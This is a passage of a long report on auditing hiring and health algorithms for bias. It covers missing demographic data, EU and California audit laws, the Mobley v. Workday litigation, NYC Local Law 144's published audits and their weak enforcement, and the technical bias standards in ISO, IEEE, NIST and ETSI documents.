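Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients because the hospital's patients had reported their own race. The researchers chose to count anyone who identified as Black as Black, even if the person also reported another race, so they could not study overlapping racial identities. Another auditor might have put people of several races in a separate category, but would then have had a smaller sample.

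Many organisations have no such records. Auditors and vendors told Bloomberg Government that disability bias is hard to test for because the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking people to disclose a disability. Age data can be missing too. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to Workday's filings, the plaintiffs' expert in the lawsuit against the company did not analyse age because the data exchanged as evidence before trial did not include it.

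An auditor can leave out people whose group is unknown, but those people may differ from the rest. Suppose 60 of the 100 group B applicants state their group. The model selects 24 of those 60 and 7 of the other 40. The auditor would calculate a selection rate of 40% for group B instead of the true 31%, and an impact ratio of 0.77 instead of 0.60.

The alternative is to estimate group membership. A common US method combines a person's surname with their address:

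P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in the applicant's area. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. The method assumes that, within each group, surname and area are unrelated.

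Random errors in these estimates make a gap look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and an auditor puts a share m of each into the wrong one, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2m)

| Wrongly classified | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 52.0% | 31.0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 47.8% | 35.2% | 0.74 |
| 30% | 45.7% | 37.3% | 0.82 |

With 30% of people in the wrong group, the model passes the four-fifths rule. Non-random errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the method correctly classifies everyone in group A but mistakes 20 of the 100 people in group B for members of group A, because they live in mostly group A neighbourhoods. If the model selects 11 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80, the measured selection rates are 52.5% for group A and 25% for group B, a ratio of 0.48. Auditors who rely on estimated groups should therefore check the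 estimates against people whose group they know, and report how much the result could change.

Privacy law also makes audits harder in the EU, where Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other matters unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but European data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can freely refuse a request from an employer. Auditors can test for bias by sex and age more easily because Article 9 does not list them.

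The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, created another exception for detecting and correcting bias. It let providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring models, process sensitive data under these conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The provider must secure the data, restrict who can use it and record why it needed it.
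- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

The ban on access by other parties complicates independent audits. An outside auditor might have to send test code to the provider, receive only group totals, and trust that the provider ran the code on the right records. The 2024 exception also left out deployers, although an employer that buys a model is more likely than its vendor to hold applicants' records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that a political agreement has postponed the Act's high-risk requirements while officials complete standards and guidance.

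### What different kinds of access can reveal

An auditor who can only query a model avoids the demographic data problem by inventing applicants and assigning their race or sex, but the audit then leaves out real applicants.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Change a name or attribute and compare the results | Effects on the people who actually apply |
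| Decision records with groups | Measure selection rates and, with outcomes, error rates | Why a gap arose |
| Records, training data, target and code | Trace a gap to its cause and try other targets | Anything the company never recorded |

Queries would probably have missed the fault in the health algorithm. Two invented patients with the same insurance claims but different races could receive the same score, so the test would find no bias. But Black patients were usually sicker than white patients with the same score, which only medical records could show. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that outsiders can document disparities but can only guess at the causes without the training data, the objective and the prediction method.

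Outsiders may be unable to get access to a company's bias tests, even through a lawsuit. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a federal magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were done to provide legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had said in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege.

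The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs could not get those records from the vendor, even though some customers had told them to ask Workday. But she ordered Workday to hand over documents about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools as its customers. PYMNTS, summarising an article from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, so the privilege may protect its analysis more than the data.

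Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible advice for a client, and it may encourage companies to test more thoroughly because a bad result is less likely to end up in court. But it also lets a company advertise its testing while keeping the results secret.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can publish

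Companies usually pay for their own audits, which doesn't by itself make the results wrong. But a company can make its models look fairer without falsifying any numbers. It can submit its best model, exclude subgroups, as the pymetrics contract did, or keep a bad report secret. It can also exaggerate a good report. According to Bloomberg Government, critics accused the hiring software company HireVue of "audit-washing", alleging that it had mischaracterised the results of a 2021 audit by an outside firm. An auditor who cannot publish the full report has little chance to correct such a description.

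Auditors had few common rules when researchers first surveyed them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, and drew on a survey of 152 people and interviews with 10. It recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of key findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and formal evaluation of auditors. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale et al., 2024) drew on interviews with 35 audit practitioners and a review of hundreds of tools. Many of the tools helped auditors set standards and evaluate systems, but they gave much less help with discovering harms or using the findings to hold someone accountable.

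Disclosure can partly make up for missing standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, recommended that auditors without a consensus standard "show their work", including their choice of methods and their criteria for independence. Readers could then see which subgroups an auditor left out, even if they could not repeat the tests.

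### California's two audit laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who audit companies' compliance with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for expert assessors. Neither law prescribes a bias metric, names groups to compare or sets a threshold for failure.

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This makes it a process audit, and the definition seems to leave out a journalist or academic who tests a model only through queries.

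Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so two auditors could legally use different bias tests and reach opposite conclusions. Auditors must also give the state their operating procedure, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The state will publish this information, though auditors may remove trade secrets, so customers could compare auditors' stated methods before hiring one.

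AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence:

- Auditors may accept reasonable pay for the audit but must have no other interest or relationship that would be likely to impair their independence.
- They may not evaluate systems or controls that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
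- An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, a 2025 draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law allows them to join as soon as their part in the audit ends. Licensed accountants can meet the independence requirements by following their profession's rules.

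The auditor must give the client a report covering the audit's scope, results, deficiencies and possible remedies. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access, which could reveal that the auditor relied on the client's summaries. Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can remove offenders from the register. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so outsiders will struggle to spot a bad audit.

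SB 813 requires the same agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The company being assessed may pay the organisation market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. Each organisation must send the agency and the Legislature an annual summary of its methods and any funding changes that bear on its independence.

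No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A 2025 draft went much further and presumed that developers with a certified model were not liable. Dropping that provision was wise while the law let assessors propose their own metrics, because a developer could have gained legal protection by choosing an assessor with an easy test.

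Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a standard or defined set of expectations, and called the laws a small step towards one. SB 813 could help create such a standard, since the agency must convene working groups to identify standards. The groups include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the law does not require them to address bias.

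### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

Whether vendors are legally liable for bias affects who has a reason to commission an audit. An employer can be liable for a biased hiring process even if it bought the software, but Workday argues that it is only a software vendor and made none of the challenged decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its tools. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

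Nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates, so Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. But she accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Workday had acted as an agent or discriminated. Lin also rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claims.

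In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states and countries, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, as Claims Journal reported. The following month she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

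The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened most of the people in the age collective.

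Workday's point about configuration matters to auditors as well as judges, since a test of one customer's settings may not apply to another's. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker, because most applications end that way everywhere. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about 8 per 100 applications. If offers were that rare for every group, people would report rejection whether or not the feature was biased.

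The same figures limit what Mobley's own experience can prove. If each application had an independent 8% chance of an offer, about one in 4,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Finding out whether the software disadvantages Black or older applicants requires selection rates by group, ideally from before and after each employer switched on a feature.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If vendors can be liable as agents, Workday and its competitors will have a strong reason to run such tests across their customers, with far larger samples than most employers have. If only employers can be liable, each will have to audit software it did not build, with data from only its own applicants.

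## New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, even if another company built the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law specifies a metric and the groups to compare, but it gives auditors wide discretion over data and sets no threshold for failure.

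### Which tools need an audit

The text of the law, in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score or a recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The department's 2023 rule limits that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
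- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Two employers can buy the same scoring model and only one of them need an audit. An employer that bases 40% of each decision on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references needs one. An employer that weights the three equally doesn't, although the score matters nearly as much.

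The job must also be tied to an office in the city. Software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply is exempt because those people have not yet applied for a specific job, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

Auditors must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. During the audit, they also must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission one audit and share it with all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid one.

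Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may request another selection process, but the rule does not require employers to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nonetheless refers to a right to "opt out" by making this request.

### The required calculations

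For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of these. A full audit therefore has 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and report the group's size and selection rate. The law does not require tests for age or disability. Its categories come from the federal report on employees' race and sex that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting, so the city may need to write its own list.

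If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / all people in the group

The median is the middle score of the applicants in the audit, but few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 52 from A and 48 from B score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are from A and 5 from B, the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

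The city's rule illustrates the method with a hypothetical tool that scores "culture fit". The tool scores 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, because the law does not require employers to act on audit results. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles complaints about it. Illinois took a more direct approach in January 2026, when it banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

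The rule does not require auditors to test whether a low ratio is statistically significant. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

### Which data auditors may use

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' use of the tool. Auditors may pool data from several employers, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs and pooling hides bias in some of them. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributes its own records, but there is no minimum amount. It could add 50 applicants to a dataset of 100,000 and publish ratios that reveal almost nothing about its own hiring.

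If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning data from any other source. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any requirements for test data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from.

The official guidance also bars auditors from estimating people's race or sex, for example from their names and addresses. The ban prevents the errors that such estimates cause, but it may reward employers for not collecting demographic data. An employer that never asks applicants about their race can use test data instead, and its published audit may then be based on invented applicants.

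### What 116 published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, by 11 auditors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position.

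| Finding | Share |
|---|---:|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date of first use found, though the law requires one | 86% of audits |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% of audits |
| Historical data | 75% of reports |
| Test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

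Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier count by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit has 23 unrelated ones, there is a 61% chance that at least one will be low. The 53% therefore does not mean that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio by race, or by race and sex together, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

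An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the law divides each group's rate by the highest one. Most of the audits with such ratios were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools. DCI's way of combining data sometimes produced a comparison group that did not have the highest rate. The 54% therefore mainly reflects one firm's method and does not show that half of all auditors misread the rule.

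The choice of comparison group can still change a result. The rule lets auditors exclude very small groups from the ratios, but does not specify whether an excluded group can still be the comparison group. One other audit seems to have used the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of the large group with the highest rate and 45% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 if the auditor divides by 60% and 0.90 if by 50%.

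Some of the test data had no apparent connection to how the tool treats people. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. If every group's scores come from the same range of random numbers, a large enough test will produce ratios close to 1 no matter how biased the tool is. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Historical data was also a problem, because readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer named on the report. The law allows employers to share results, and JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each published audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

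Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although employers must renew the audit every year if they keep using the tool. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Several of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

The law sets no passing score, but some companies set their own. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, though the public version of the audit did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group.

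### How much missing data can change a result

The law requires an audit to report how many people it left out because their race or sex was unknown. In several audits they far outnumbered the people whose race and sex were known. Gerchick and colleagues used these counts to calculate how far each published ratio could be from the true one. They assumed that everyone of unknown background belonged to the group in question. The lowest possible selection rate is the rate if the tool rejected them all, and the highest is the rate if it selected them all:

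selected / (known applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known applicants + unknown)

Dividing both limits by the highest selection rate of any group gives the range for the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known members of a group, 50 applicants are of unknown background, and the highest selection rate is 50%.

| Assumption | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
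|---|---:|---:|
| Unknown applicants left out, as in a published audit | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All 50 belong to the group and the tool rejected them | 40 of 150 (27%) | 0.53 |
| All 50 belong to the group and the tool selected them | 90 of 150 (60%) | 1.20 |

A published ratio of 0.80 could therefore conceal a true figure anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. (At the upper end, the group would itself be the most selected, so under the law its ratio would be 1 and the former leader's would be 0.83.)

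On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers think this worst case, in which all the people of unknown background belong to one group, is unlikely. They also tried a milder assumption, that these people are divided between groups in the same proportions as everyone else. If the group in the example made up 40% of known applicants, it would get 20 of the 50 unknown ones, and the range would narrow to 0.67–1.0. On the milder assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios are actually below 0.8.

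Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone about their race. The employer already knows the tool's decisions on the 50 people, and Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report them. Suppose the tool selected 20 and rejected 30. In the worst case, all 30 rejected people belong to the group and none of the selected ones do, so the selection rate is 40 of 130 and the ratio is 0.62. In the best case, only the 20 selected people belong to it, and the ratio is 1.0. The city could require this extra figure with little extra work for employers, since they already report the number of unknown applicants.

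### Employers that publish nothing

Only a small share of employers have published audits. In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

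Nobody outside the companies can know how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer for which researchers found no audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software has too little influence to count. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Or it might have seen a bad result and decided to hide it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, researchers can count those that comply but not those that fail to.

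This discretion also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. An employer with a poor result can give the score less weight, decide it no longer needs to publish an audit, and keep using the software. If employers with poor results do this more often than others, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Wright and colleagues think such choices may help explain why so few published ratios are below 0.8.

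The penalties give employers little reason to publish unfavorable audit results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, even after the federal retreat from disparate impact, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

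### Weak enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The department had a formal procedure for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it made little use of either. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement,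 but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These companies had at least tried to comply, so the 17 potential violations can't be used to estimate how many employers break the law. The Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and complaints for other users of hiring software, and the department could do the same.

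The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that it had not received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach".

The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants may also not know they have grounds to complain. Under the official guidance, they should give the tool's name and type, which they are unlikely to know if the employer broke the law by not telling them about it.

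The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, check whether employers renew their audits, consult the technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints will not reveal employers that use a tool secretly.

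### Changes in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list any hiring tools they use. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy. The staff will have to divide their attention between hiring audits and other issues, including hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices.

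More staff could fix some of the problems the Comptroller found, such as misdirected complaints and careless reviews. Investigators could also demand to know how much weight an employer gives a score, which outside researchers cannot do. But they cannot penalise an employer under Local Law 144 for a low impact ratio, or for using the same scoring model as a competitor while giving it slightly less weight. The city would have to change the law or the rule to make either possible. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

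### What the law has achieved

Despite these faults, Local Law 144 has made public some information that companies would probably have kept private. Before the law, an applicant rejected by a HireVue or Eightfold tool had little chance of seeing its selection rates by race. Companies have now published such figures for dozens of tools, and Gerchick and colleagues have combined them in a free dataset. About half the audits contain a ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unflattering results.

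The required calculations are better in some respects than those companies chose. The 2020 examination of pymetrics excluded combinations of race and sex, which the New York law requires auditors to include. The law also requires auditors to count the people they left out, and without those counts nobody could have calculated the bounds for missing data.

Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating a market for auditors and a place to try out auditing methods. California's planned register of auditors addresses one of the law's flaws by making auditors disclose their procedures to the state. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file each audit with the regulator before using a tool, in a standard format and with the tool's version number. They also recommend that the regulator keep all the audits in a public archive. These measures would have spared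 the researchers much of their search and made it obvious when an employer failed to renew an audit.

There is no good evidence that the law has reduced discrimination. Some employers may have dropped or repaired a biased tool before its first audit, a success that would not appear in any published figures. Others may have stopped using software and gone back to human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit. To measure the effect, researchers would need selection rates from before and after July 2023, including from employers that decided the law did not apply to them.

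## Technical standards for measuring and managing bias

New York City wrote its own formulas for bias audits. Most lawmakers leave such details to technical standards, documents in which engineers, companies and other interested parties agree on how to do something. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The five main documents on bias describe ways to measure or manage it, but none specifies which results make a model unacceptable. The European Union is preparing a more demanding standard, and its AI Act will give companies a legal reason to follow it.

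### What the published documents contain

ISO writes its AI documents with a sister body, the IEC, and gives them different levels of authority. An international standard records an agreement among members. A technical specification usually covers a subject that is still developing or on which members cannot yet agree on a full standard. A technical report only provides information.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, covers every phase of a system's life from data collection to use. It describes several group metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds, but gives no guidance on which to choose. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). The catalogue entry for Singapore's later adoption, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (Singapore Standards, 2026), lists the text as identical to the 2021 version,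 so its guidance predates ChatGPT despite its 2026 date.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 technical specification, covers ways to reduce unwanted bias in models that classify cases or predict a number. It applies to the hiring model in the earlier example but not to a chatbot's free text. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted it. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) stress that the specification is not a full standard and avoids the hardest questions, which are what bias is and what counts as correcting it properly.

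IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7003 in January 2025. The standard describes a process for dealing with bias while building a system. The process includes choosing validation data and stating the limits within which people should use the system. Developers record their work in a "bias profile", a term that the new European draft also uses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 1270 in 2022 as a step towards a future standard. SP 1270 distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history, from human bias in people's judgments and from statistical bias, such as that caused by an unrepresentative sample. NIST mainly warns that developers concentrate on statistical bias. In the hiring example, a prejudiced manager's job ratings reflect human bias, which checking the sample will not reveal.

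The European telecommunications standards body ETSI took a more numerical approach in its 2026 technical report TR 104 180. The report defines 18 measures of data quality, with formulas, according to *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026). The measures fall into four groups: basic quality (such as completeness), usability, fairness and privacy. The researchers behind the report also built a free tool that scores any dataset on all 18.

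ETSI's report applies bias measures to a US census dataset that developers use to train models to predict who earns more than $50,000. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the dataset earned more than that, and the report treats this nearly threefold gap as a warning sign. Testers can find the gap before anyone trains a model because it is already in the data. But the measure cannot show whether the records are wrong or women really earned less.

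The census data also failed on privacy, because age, race, sex and country together could single out some individuals. But testers need those same columns to look for bias against subgroups, so a company that removes or blurs them to improve its privacy score will make it harder to find out whether its model disadvantages, say, older Black women.

| Document | Bias metrics | Threshold | Audit procedure |
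|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Describes several | None | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Leaves the choice to the user | None | None, but covers ways to reduce bias |
| IEEE 7003 | Leaves the choice to the developer | None | None, but sets out a process for developers |
| NIST SP 1270 | Discusses them without choosing | None | None |
| ETSI TR 104 180 | Gives formulas for datasets | Treats a nearly threefold gap as a warning sign | None, but comes with a scoring tool |

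None of the five is binding by itself. If a bank required its suppliers to follow IEEE 7003, for example, the obligation would come from the contract.

### How the EU AI Act gives standards legal weight

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The duty covers biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. *AI Act*, an official summary by the European Commission, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so the duty would cover the hiring model. Article 10 does not specify a metric or a threshold.

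Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. They acquire legal weight in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. Its 2023 request included procedures for detecting bias and the potential for proxy discrimination, as Davis and Schmidt report.
2. The two bodies' joint committee on AI drafts the standard, invites public comments and revises the text before publication.
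3. The Commission checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the Act, as European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a harmonised standard has been cited, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), stresses that the presumption depends on this citation. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance another way. Most providers will probably prefer to follow the standard.

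The European Commission cited the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) describes the standard's scope as the management systems of organisations that provide AI. A provider could use the standard to organise its bias testing, but would still need to know what to test and how.

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that most high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare need no external audit before release, and that providers can themselves declare that a system is not high-risk. Compliance will therefore rest mainly on first-party audits, in which providers assess their own systems.

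A dispute over Facebook shows how a company's own view of fairness could affect its assessment. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, 93% of the people to whom Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers were women, compared with 6% for mechanics. The adverts did not target either sex. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator both concluded that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. Its owner, Meta, rejected the French decision and argued that the algorithm is meant to reach the people most interested in each advert. A provider that took this view could test how well its system predicts interest, get a good result and see no bias to correct.

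### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late preparation of standards as one reason in its preamble. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The regulation also extends the exception for processing sensitive data to deployers, so employers that buy a model can also process such data to check for bias.

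The postponement gives the standards bodies more time, but the bias standard may still arrive very late. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies aimed to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026 and planned to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. In October 2026, however, the bias standard had only just opened for public comment. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026 but no expected publication date.

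EN 18286 took just under a year to go from public comment to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard there in autumn 2027, weeks before the duties for hiring models apply. Providers that wait for the final text would have little time to collect data on groups they had not planned to test.

### What the draft bias standard requires

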